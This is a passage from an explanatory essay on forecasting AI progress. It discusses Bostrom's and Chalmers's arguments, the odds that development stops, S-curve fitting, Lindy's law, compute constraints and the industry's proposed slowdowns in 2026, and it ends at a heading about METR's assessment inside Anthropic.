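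Bostrom lists ways the conjecture could be wrong. A technology might be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would succeed. Or people might keep developing technology forever and never develop that one. A person can also accept the conjecture but deny its condition that development continues, because they expect it to stop before every possible technology has been developed.

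The conjecture includes no date, which makes it easier to defend. Bostrom observes that the distant future is not always harder to predict than the near future. It may be very hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after setting out, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five hours. Similarly, a person may be more confident that AI will one day do a given job than about whether it will do so by 2030.

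Chalmers attached a condition to every step of his argument that AI will become superintelligent:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If so, there will be AI more intelligent than any human (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If so, there will be superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse (soon after, absent defeaters).
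4. So there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. He supports the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, so he needs no trend in AI's abilities. For the second premise, he relies on a trend, saying that computer technology "always advances".

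He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back enormously, or people might decide that superintelligence would be a bad thing and block the research. Some defeaters are motivational, because people do not want to go on, and others are situational, because circumstances stop them.

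If Chalmers had defined a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence, his conclusion would have been nearly trivial: there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it. He therefore used a narrower definition, but he admits that its border is blurred and that a shortage of resources could fall on either side. The same problem arises when someone predicts that a trend will continue unless there are defeaters. If AI progress ended because each improvement had become too expensive, a forecaster could treat this as an outside event that interrupted a sound trend, or as evidence that the trend could never have lasted. A forecaster who decides afterwards can excuse any failure. Popper complained that Marxists did this. When revolution came first to Russia, which was hardly capitalist, some of them credited the unique genius of Lenin. Forecasters can avoid this by listing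 the defeaters in advance, with the probability of each.

Turning Chalmers's conclusion into a forecast requires an estimate of how likely the defeaters are. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed out in a reply that the probability of superintelligence depends on this.

### From a projection to a forecast

Suppose that a trend, if it continues, will reach some level in four years, and that in each year there is a 10% chance that development stops for good. The chance that it survives the first year is 90%. The chance that it also survives the second is 90% of that, or 81%. After three years it is 73%, and after four about 66%. With s for the yearly chance of stopping and T for the number of years the trend needs:

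chance of reaching the level = (1 − s)^T

The projection was "four years from now", and the forecast is "66% likely to happen, and in four years if it does".

Now suppose that the tests overstate today's level tenfold, which adds about two years to the wait at METR's seven-month doubling time. Those are two more years in which development might stop, so the chance falls to 53%. How much this matters depends on the risk:

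| Yearly chance that development stops | Level 4 years away | Level 6 years away | Level 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 89% | 82% |
| 5% | 81% | 74% | 60% |
| 10% | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| 20% | 41% | 26% | 11% |

If the risk that development stops is 2% a year, the tenfold error lowers the chance of reaching the predicted capability by less than four percentage points. At 20% a year, it reduces that chance by more than a third. Errors in the growth rate matter more. If the true doubling time is twice as long as the forecaster thinks, a four-year wait becomes eight years, and at a 10% yearly risk the chance falls from 66% to 43%.

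The 10% is only an example. Nobody has measured the yearly chance that AI development will stop, and a single yearly number leaves out two complications.

The risk that development stops can change from year to year. A farmer who raises chickens for meat kills them when they are heavy enough, so each day's feeding brought Russell's chicken closer to death while adding to its evidence that it was safe. If AI development becomes more expensive or more alarming, that risk may rise in the same way. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 4% and rises by three percentage points a year. The chance of reaching a level four years away is then 70%, slightly higher than before. For a level six years away it is 48%, so the tenfold error now lowers the chance by 22 points instead of 13, because the extra years are the most dangerous.

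The forecaster may also not know the yearly risk that development stops. Suppose the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be zero or 20%. The average is 10%, but the chance of reaching a level four years away is 70%, and the chance for a level ten years away is 55%, compared with 35% in the table. The chance stays above 50% however distant the level is, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero. Each year without a stop should also make the forecaster think the lower risk is more likely.

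### What a measurement error costs after a stop

When measurements overstate AI's current ability, continued growth makes up the difference within a few doublings, so the predicted ability only arrives late. But if development stops, the difference remains, and people are left with less capable AI than the measurements indicated.

Naam found that on real tasks inside OpenAI, the horizon at 80% success was about 33 times shorter than the benchmarks implied. If development stopped when the benchmark figure reached 167 hours, a month of human work, and the gap were still 33-fold, AI could reliably do tasks of about five hours. Had growth continued at the recent rate, AI would have reliably done month-long tasks about 18 months later. With development stopped, the limit would stay at about five hours unless people found better ways to use existing models.

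How much work AI can already do matters even without a forecast. If development had stopped in November 2026, METR's tasks suggest the best AI could have done a week's work, while OpenAI's records of its own researchers' requests suggest a morning's at most. Someone who expects ten more years of growth can treat this difference as a detail, but it is most of what matters to an employer deciding what to do with that year's AI.

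The earlier advice to measure the growth rate rather than the level therefore suits a forecaster who is confident that development will continue. The more likely a stop seems, the more useful it is to find out what today's AI can actually do. Critics such as Witkin, who think the level is badly overstated, thus have a stronger case if they can also show that progress is likely to end soon.

### Pauses, ends and losses

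People who say that development might "stop" can mean very different things. Bostrom's essay includes two relevant kinds of scenario for humanity as a whole. In a plateau, technology levels off and people keep what they have. In a collapse, they lose much of it and may have to build it up again.

It is easier to imagine existing AI capabilities lasting than being lost. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy can keep using it as long as there are chips and electricity to run it. If all training ended tomorrow, AI could still do everything it can do today, and it would probably become more useful for some years as people attached better tools to it and learned which jobs to give it. Its performance at work could therefore rise even while its benchmark scores stayed flat.

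AI abilities disappear only if the model files, the chips or the skills to use them are lost, or if the models' owners withdraw them and nobody else has a copy. A chart of record scores, such as METR's, would not show this loss, because a record never goes down, even when the model that set it is no longer available to anyone.

Bostrom doubts that humanity would lose technology forever. Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies have carried on. He finds it hard to think of a way people could survive even a worldwide collapse and yet never rebuild. He also argues that difficulty alone would not stop progress permanently if people could divide the work into feasible steps, because the work would only take longer. A permanent plateau would require a special kind of difficulty, such as an enormously complex system that works only if every part is perfect, and that nobody can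 build by trial and error or by testing the parts separately. AI models are complex, but companies develop them largely by trial and error, and a model with many faults can still be useful. This is a reason to expect that AI development would eventually resume if it stopped.

If growth resumes after a pause from the same level and at the same rate, the forecast date is delayed by the length of the pause. If abilities have also been lost, the forecast needs the same correction as for a measurement error in the starting level. Losing nine tenths of the time horizon would add about two years at a doubling time of seven months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because people rebuilding something already know that it is possible and often remember how they did it.

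If some stops are only pauses, AI is more likely to reach a given level eventually. Suppose again that the level is four years away and that development has a 10% chance of stopping each year, but that half of all stops are pauses, after which development resumes where it left off. The chance of reaching the level on schedule is still 66%. But only a permanent stop, which has a 5% chance of happening each year, can prevent AI from ever reaching the level, so the chance that it gets there eventually is 81%.

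The claims by Bostrom and Chalmers belong with the 81%. A thirty-year pause would not contradict Bostrom's conjecture, because development would not have ceased, and it would fit easily within the centuries that Chalmers allows. But it would make a forecast for 2030 wrong. Bostrom challenges people who think some technology will never arrive to say whether they mean not in 50 years, not in 200 or not in 10,000. People who expect AI to reach some capability can answer the same question, and a trend line helps them only with the first few years.

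## Can anyone tell in advance when a trend will flatten?

A war or a law could stop AI development, but a trend can also flatten without an outside event, because the process behind it reaches its limits. People who distrust AI forecasts often say that every exponential ends.

Exponential growth in anything that uses up physical resources must eventually end. A population of a thousand that grew by 0.9% a year would, after 20,000 years, contain about as many people as there are atoms in the observable universe. The growth would have to stop before then, but the calculation gives no reason to expect it to stop in this century rather than the next. It is less clear that growth in AI's time horizon must end, since an AI that could do any task would have an infinite one. But the chips, electricity and money that companies use to lengthen the horizon are all limited.

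### Early growth and the ceiling

The usual model of a trend that flattens is the S-curve, which starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. The total number of cases in an epidemic often follows one. Each patient infects several others at first, but later most of the people they meet have already had the disease. The most common S-curve is the logistic curve, which grows by this rule:

dy/dt = k × y × (1 − y/L)

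Here y is the quantity, k is its initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost 1 and the rule is the same as for exponential growth. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The solution is:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The date t₀ is the midpoint, when the curve reaches half its ceiling and the gains per year start to shrink. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, which leaves:

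y(t) ≈ L × e^(−k·t₀) × e^(k·t)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve is nearly exponential. Early measurements can establish its growth rate k and the product L × e^(−k·t₀), where L is the ceiling and t₀ is the midpoint, but not L and t₀ separately. If the ceiling is ten times higher and the midpoint comes 3.3 doubling times later, the product is unchanged and the early part of the curve looks the same.

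The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below its initial exponential trend equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. So if AI's time horizon were following a logistic curve, even at the midpoint it would be only one doubling behind its old trend, or three and a half months at the recent rate. METR's error intervals for single models are wider than that gap.

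The table shows three possible futures for a time horizon that is 40 hours in November 2026. The curves all start with a doubling time of three and a half months and differ only in their ceilings.

| Months from November 2026 | No ceiling | Ceiling of 4,000 hours | Ceiling of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 3.7 hours | 3.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| +12 | 431 hours | 392 hours | 218 hours |
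| +24 | 4,640 hours | 2,160 hours | 370 hours |

The three curves are within about 10% of one another a year before the forecast, but two years after it the highest is more than twelve times the lowest.

### How badly do early fits predict the ceiling?

Even a forecaster who knows that the data come from a logistic curve can't find the ceiling early. Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, simulated noisy measurements from a curve with a ceiling of 1 and tried to estimate the ceiling from them. The fitting software failed to produce an estimate when the data ended well before the curve's midpoint or right at it. When the data continued to 88% of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70 over many repetitions. The range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only when the data reached 95% of the ceiling.

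More measurements of the early part of an S-curve don't help much. A reader of Cook's post tried 10,000 measurements, which fixed the growth rate to within about 10% but still left the ceiling poorly determined. Crozier ran a similar exercise in *Forecasting s-curves is hard* and found the correct curve only once the data had begun to level off.

Real processes are harder to predict because they may not be logistic. In logistic growth, the proportional growth rate falls gradually from the start, so perfect measurements would reveal the slowdown. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes an S-curve whose proportional growth rate stays constant until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Below that point the curve is a pure exponential, and even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Something like this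 can happen when a new product spreads first among enthusiasts, whose behaviour may not indicate how many reluctant people will eventually buy it.

Early fits also err in a predictable direction. Sandberg and colleagues report that these fits typically put the midpoint close to the present, whenever the forecast is made. In a simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint moved forward with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. Early fits also tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, and Sandberg and colleagues often found that the true ceiling was much higher.

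Forecasters have also expected oil production to level off too early. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert fitted a bell-shaped curve to yearly production, which corresponds to an S-curve in cumulative production, and predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have since repeatedly predicted an imminent peak, but production has kept rising. In July 2020 a team using a logistic model forecast about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide by the end of the pandemic. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote a year later, there had already been at least ten times as many cases.

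S-curve forecasts work better when the ceiling is known independently of the data. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, and no benchmark score can exceed 100%. A forecaster who knows the ceiling and sees a score climb past a third of it has a fair chance of predicting when the score will level off. But a benchmark score flattens at 100% because there are no questions left to get right, so this method can't predict when AI progress itself will flatten.

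In the forum discussion *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, one side argues that forecasters should include a bend anyway, because everybody knows it will come and a model with a bend is more complete. Another participant agrees that it will come but replies that forecasters can use this knowledge only if they have a good reason to put the limit in a particular place, and that most attempts to date a bend have been far off. Knowing that a bend will come is a good reason to widen the range of a long-term forecast, but it does little to justify lowering the forecast for next year.

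### The Wharton forecast

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to METR's time horizons for the fifteen models that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint was June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had fitted the same kind of curve and put the midpoint far in the future.

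The two teams probably disagreed mostly because they measured error differently. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in minutes, so missing a three-hour horizon by 20 minutes counted the same as missing a one-minute horizon by 20 minutes. The early models, with horizons of seconds or minutes, therefore hardly affected the fit. It depended mainly on the models since September 2024, whose horizons in minutes had risen in roughly a straight line, like the middle of an S-curve. METR fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where an error of a factor of two counts equally at every length. Measured in minutes, the S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fair, because each curve was fitted to minimize a different kind of error.

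They also proposed an explanation. In their model, a time horizon is the product of two abilities:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

The base ability comes from training larger models on more data. Reasoning ability counts as zero for all models except the reasoning models released since September 2024. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and c₁ and c₂ set how much each contributes. The fit put the midpoint of the base curve at November 21, 2024, and the midpoint of the reasoning curve at June 6, 2026. On this account, reasoning began to drive progress just as growth in the base ability was slowing, so the combined curve looked like a single exponential. Without another breakthrough of the same size, progress would level off soon after the summer of 2026. Ge and colleagues left it to others to judge whether such a breakthrough was likely.

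The researchers acknowledged the main weakness of their analysis. They had tested every curve only on the data they had fitted it to, and their model had more adjustable numbers than METR's line, which makes a close fit easier. They thought this was unavoidable with so few AI models, and said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. When the paper became a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, it was given a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

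New models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which this one placed around June 2025. The best models released just before and after that date had time horizons of between one hour and a little over two, so the implied ceiling was about four hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the data, was already above four hours, though with a very wide confidence interval. Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in the month the paper was published, and the best models of November 2026 reached about a working week.

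The two-part model did better for a while because its predictions stayed close to METR's seven-month line until about July 3, 2026. But that line was too low by a factor of about four in April. METR's November measurements, which cover the months after the predicted bend, show a doubling time of 3.6 months and no flattening.

Forecasters who expected rapid growth also underestimated it. On January 14, a METR staff member published software forecasts for 2026 that already felt much too conservative by February, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Ge and colleagues were right that the data of early 2026 couldn't exclude a plateau, but they had less reason to think that the data favoured one.

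### Lindy's law

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander agrees that exponentials end, but points out that they need not end at the time someone is analysing them. He cites the Wharton paper, the long run of forecasts that solar installations would level off, and the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow, but birth rates kept falling at the old pace.

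Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process behind it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can say roughly when it will peak. If nobody understands the process, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

A short derivation gives the probabilities. Suppose that a trend has lasted T years and that we are seeing it at a random moment in its life. Let u be the fraction of its life that has passed, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend's whole life is T/u years. It will last more than t further years if T/u is greater than T + t, which means that u is less than T/(T + t). The chance of that is:

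chance of lasting t more years = T / (T + t)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. It has a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

He writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but seven is the median, since the chance of lasting t more years is one half when t equals T. The mean is infinite. The formula gives a 10% chance of lasting another 63 years, a 1% chance of 693 and a 0.1% chance of almost 7,000. Each time the chance falls tenfold, the duration grows about tenfold, so longer and longer durations keep adding about the same amount to the mean. The formula can't be right about such long durations for AI. If training compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year for 63 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^35, far more than the Earth could supply.

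A forecaster can instead choose a version of the law in which the mean remaining life is seven years. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that the chance of survival is then the square of T/(T + t), and that the two versions can't both be true. The squared formula raises the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 40% and lowers the median remaining life to less than three years. Alexander's 22% depends on using the unsquared version, and he says he doesn't know what it means to assume such a distribution for AI.

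Ord also shows that something close to the law can hold without any assumption about random moments. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows that chance, and at the outset every value seems equally likely. Pierre-Simon Laplace solved the equivalent problem for balls drawn from an urn. By his solution, a trend that has lasted seven years has an 8/9 chance of surviving the next year and, if it does, a 9/10 chance of surviving the year after. So it has a 20% chance of ending within two years. The yearly risk stays the same as the trend ages, but each year of survival is evidence that the risk was low all along.

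This reasoning fails if the risk grows fast enough. Ord finds that the effect holds if the risk rises in proportion to some power of the trend's age, but disappears if the risk rises exponentially, as a person's risk of dying does in later life. AI progress has needed exponentially more computing power each year. If the risk of running short rises with the amount needed, the trend's risk of ending grows more like a person's risk of dying, and its past survival is much less reassuring.

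### How old is the trend?

Lindy's law also needs a starting date, and there are several possible ones for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the landmark discoveries behind today's language models. Most of the starting dates in the table come from that list, and the percentages are calculated as T/(T + t).

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it ends within 10 years |
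|---|---|---|---|
| 2010: modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 38% |
| 2017: the transformer, the design behind language models | 9 years | 18% | 53% |
| 2019: GPT-2, the start of METR's chart | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| 2022: chatbots | 4 years | 33% | 71% |
| 2024: reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 83% |

The right row depends on what counts as the trend. Somebody who asks whether AI will keep improving at all might choose 2010. The last row fits a projection of the recent doubling time of three and a half months, because that pattern began in about 2024. Alexander's wording also supports the last row, because he says that the time until a mysterious trend changes shape should be about the time since it last changed. METR's line changed shape in 2024, when it became steeper.

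That change also shows that a trend can end by speeding up as well as by flattening. The 50% in the last row covers every way the recent pattern could break, including another speed-up. Lindy's law gives no way to divide that 50% between faster and slower growth.

### Is 2026 a random moment?

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott is the best-known advocate of the random-moment argument. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old, and he gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell twenty years later. Gott later applied the argument to Broadway plays, the journal *Nature* and the human species.

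*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) tests the rule on cases where people already know the answer. Under the rule, a guest at a stranger's 50th birthday party would have to give her a one-in-three chance of living past 150. A prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and sees that 20 minutes have passed, would have to think he probably has more than ten minutes left.

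According to Caves, it is a mistake to keep treating the moment at which we observe a trend as random after we learn the trend's age. Before we know its age, we can reasonably assume that we are as likely to be early in the trend's life as late. Learning that the trend is seven years old rules out total lives shorter than seven years, but should leave our other expectations as they were. Those expectations match Gott's rule only if we know of no time scale for the process, so that seven years and seven centuries seem equally natural.

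Caves also thinks that Gott's successes prove little, because the rule's 95% intervals are so wide. For a seven-year-old AI trend, the rule gives a 95% chance that the trend will last between two months and 273 years more, so nearly any outcome would count as a success.

Forecasters know some time scales for AI, such as roughly how long it takes to build a data center, and they have records of how long rapid growth lasted in other technologies. Alexander replies that people who think they understand the process should present their model, including its assumptions about data centers and algorithms, and explain where it differs from other people's. That is a fair demand of someone who only repeats that exponentials end. But most forecasters partly understand the process, and for them Lindy's law is at best a starting point to adjust.

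The moment when people notice a trend isn't random either. METR published its chart only after six years of growth. If a trend attracts the most attention near its peak, most people hear about it late, and the rule will make them too optimistic about how much longer it will last. The rule will make researchers who follow a field from its beginnings too pessimistic.

### When one technology replaces another

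Some long trends consist of several S-curves in a row. Alexander notes that in aviation, each kind of engine improved quickly, neared its limits and was replaced by a better one. The table gives official world speed records.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Nieuport-Delage NiD 29V | piston | 275 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | piston | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston | 755 |
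| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | jet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | jet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | jet | 3,530 |

The speed record for piston-engined aircraft rose by only 6% between 1934 and 1939. In 2017 a piston-engined aircraft reached 855 km/h, 13% faster than the 1939 record. Someone who studied propellers in 1939 could have correctly predicted that they were near their limit and still underestimated how fast aircraft would fly, because jets were about to replace them.

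Between 1945 and 1965 the air speed record doubled about every eleven years. Had that continued, the record in 2026 would be about 140,000 km/h, more than three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Instead it rose by 6% in the next eleven years and has not been broken since. Lindy's law would also have done badly. Applied in 1965, it would have put the median end of the trend in 1985, counting from the first jet record, or in 2027, counting from the Wright brothers' flight in 1903. This is one case, chosen with hindsight, but it shows that a trend that looks steady can stop almost at once.

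Engineers knew how to go faster. In 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, flew at 7,274 km/h, though it belonged to a different class from the jets. Alexander says the jet record stopped rising because people lacked the economic and political will to build anything better. A forecaster who calculated the physical limits of flight would therefore have expected the record to keep rising, but might have foreseen the plateau by asking who would pay for a faster plane.

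How smooth a stack of S-curves looks depends on when new ones arrive. Ge and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which several technologies multiply one another's effects and their midpoints are evenly spaced. While all the technologies are in their early phase, their growth rates add up. The total growth rate drops each time one levels off, and the curve is flat after the last one, so growth from a fixed set of technologies keeps slowing. To keep the line straight on a logarithmic scale, a new technology has to take off about as often as an old one levels off. If this picture fits AI, the steeper line since 2024 would suggest that reasoning methods arrived before the older ones were exhausted.

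Optimists argue that people who study the limits of today's methods tend to predict too early that a trend will flatten, as the 1939 propeller expert did, because they can't foresee what will replace those methods. Skeptics answer that nothing guarantees that a replacement will arrive in time, and that none has broken the SR-71's speed record in fifty years.

The list of AI landmarks has evidence for both sides. Since 2010 the gaps between entries have been seven, five and two years, which suggests that a successor to reasoning models might not be far off. But the last entry before 2010 is the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network from 1967, which leaves a gap of 43 years.

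## What could slow, stop or speed up AI progress?

Forecasters can watch the inputs to AI for signs that progress will change, just as someone who watched budgets in the 1960s might have foreseen that the jet speed record would stop rising. A model's capability depends mostly on how much computing power is used to train it and how good the training methods are. Better methods come from researchers and their experiments and, increasingly, from AI.

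Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast these inputs have grown. The computing capacity of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. The leading companies' staff doubled or tripled every year between 2023 and 2025. Estimates of the yearly improvement in training methods range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. A tenfold improvement means a given result takes a tenth of the computation it took a year before.

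A trend line through test scores bends only after progress has slowed, but inputs to AI development, such as data centers under construction, can give some warning. Inputs can also help forecasters judge whether a sudden speedup will last. It probably won't if it came from one unusually large training run, but it might if it came from a better way of doing research.

### How long can computing power keep growing?

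Cunningham and colleagues think electric power, capital or the size of the wider economy may eventually limit the growth of computing power. The limit on capital is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a company spends $20 billion on computing for research in 2026, and a dollar buys 40% more computation each year. To keep its computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, the company has to multiply its spending by 3.3/1.4, or about 2.4, every year. It would spend about $620 billion in 2030 and $19 trillion in 2034, more than half of what the United States now produces in a year. A company that started at $5 billion would reach $19 trillion less than two years later.

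So this growth can't last far into the 2030s unless AI makes the economy much larger. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop that could do this, in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Individual companies already benefit from this loop as their revenue grows, but it would work more slowly across the whole economy.

Some researchers cited by Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of good data could hold models back. Others argue that most improvements in methods let a model learn more from the same data, so a shortage might never matter.

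Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used OpenAI's spending forecasts to project that the company's computing power will grow at about the historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and ideas at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and found nothing likely to hold progress back within twelve months. According to Infobae, METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

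### What slower computing does to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues also worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's line. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute (training computation times the efficiency of the methods). Methods improve when researchers run experiments, and experiments need chips too. A company whose computing power grows more slowly therefore loses twice, because its training runs grow more slowly and so does its stock of discoveries. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power:

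future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

Halving the growth rate of computing power, from 3.3-fold a year to about 1.8-fold, doubles the time horizon's doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which models share methods but differ in size. Over a roughly ten-thousandfold range of training computation, the logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation, and one slope fitted both families well. The line levelled off slightly at the highest levels of computation, and the researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

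When the formula uses OpenAI's plans, AI reaches a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. These dates are based on METR's older trend, in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and it has since grown much faster. The table applies the same rule to a horizon that is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every three and a half months. It assumes that the growth rate of computing power halves in January 2028.

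| Time horizon | Computing power keeps its pace | Its growth rate halves in January 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | June 2027 | June 2027 | none |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | December 2028 | 6 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | June 2029 | late 2030 | 17 months |

A slowdown in 2028 doesn't delay milestones that AI passes before then, and it delays later milestones more the further they are beyond 2028. Whitfill and colleagues found such long delays because they started from a slower trend, which puts milestones later.

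The model's main weakness is its openly stated assumption that only chips, not researchers, limit the development of better methods. AI that does research therefore can't speed up progress in the model, however good it gets. Kwa and colleagues had expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of the time horizon only somewhat, because companies would partly compensate by investing more in methods.

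### Was reinforcement learning a one-off boost?

Companies may also have made some of their recent gains in a way they can't repeat. Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which at first took far less computation than pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies could therefore expand it rapidly. If pretraining takes 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning takes one, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase doesn't quite double the total, but a third multiplies it by five and a half. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

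*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, suggested that if this expansion was driving progress, it could probably continue for not much more than a year. The post also mentions Toby Ord's view that the main driver was letting models use more computation on each answer, which would run out too. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had raised the possibility of a one-time boost, but they thought it more likely that this kind of training would make the horizon grow faster than it had between 2019 and 2024. They have been right so far. In November 2026, near the end of the year that the forum post allowed, METR's tests still gave a doubling time of 3.6 months.

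A slowdown could still come, but it wouldn't undo the gains. According to the post, the horizon would be about ten times longer after two years of doubling every three and a half months than after two years of doubling every seven. Even if growth then returned permanently to the old rate, AI would reach every later milestone about two years earlier than on the old trend.

One very large training run can have a similar effect. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible explanations for why Claude Mythos Preview came out ahead of the trend. The result might have been a fluke. Anthropic had been behind on the capabilities index and might have caught up. Or it might have increased its training computation by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much, which suggests that it was about five times larger, and no company can keep increasing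 its models' size like that every few months. If the larger training run explains the result, Anthropic brought forward progress that would have come later.

### Slowing down by choice

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a halt by one company would only change who leads. Tom's Hardware, which reported this, thought it obvious that the rivals would never agree.

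On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the whole AI industry to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes its three stages. Independent evaluators would start working inside AI companies, then companies in the United States and other democracies would coordinate, and eventually there would be some international coordination that included China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

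Some of the same people have asked for something weaker than a pause. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, reproduces a joint statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories think society may need "the option to buy time", and observe that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, and use the time to improve security and alignment (making sure AI does what people intend). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is moving well over 100 people to this work and may extend the delay. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will also wait 14 days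 after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The delay will hardly affect forecasts. Even a full six weeks is less than half of the recent doubling time, and the real effect is probably smaller. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods on smaller models, so they will start the large run in January with better ones than they had in November. Other companies haven't stopped, and pretraining is only one stage in making a model.

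A waiting period of 60 to 90 days could matter more. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, roughly one to two months apart. If the rule covered each of them, Anthropic's researchers would always be working with a model one or two generations old. The delay would slow only the part of progress that AI speeds up.

Critics doubt that the six-week delay is much of a concession. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the critic accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing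 the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example of safety, and so encourages others to race.

Most leading AI companies said they would welcome a joint slowdown, but the two governments that could enforce one refused. One company pausing alone would barely change the forecast date. For a forecaster who includes a yearly chance that development stops, most of that chance therefore comes from those governments changing their minds, or from a war or a financial crash.

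### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

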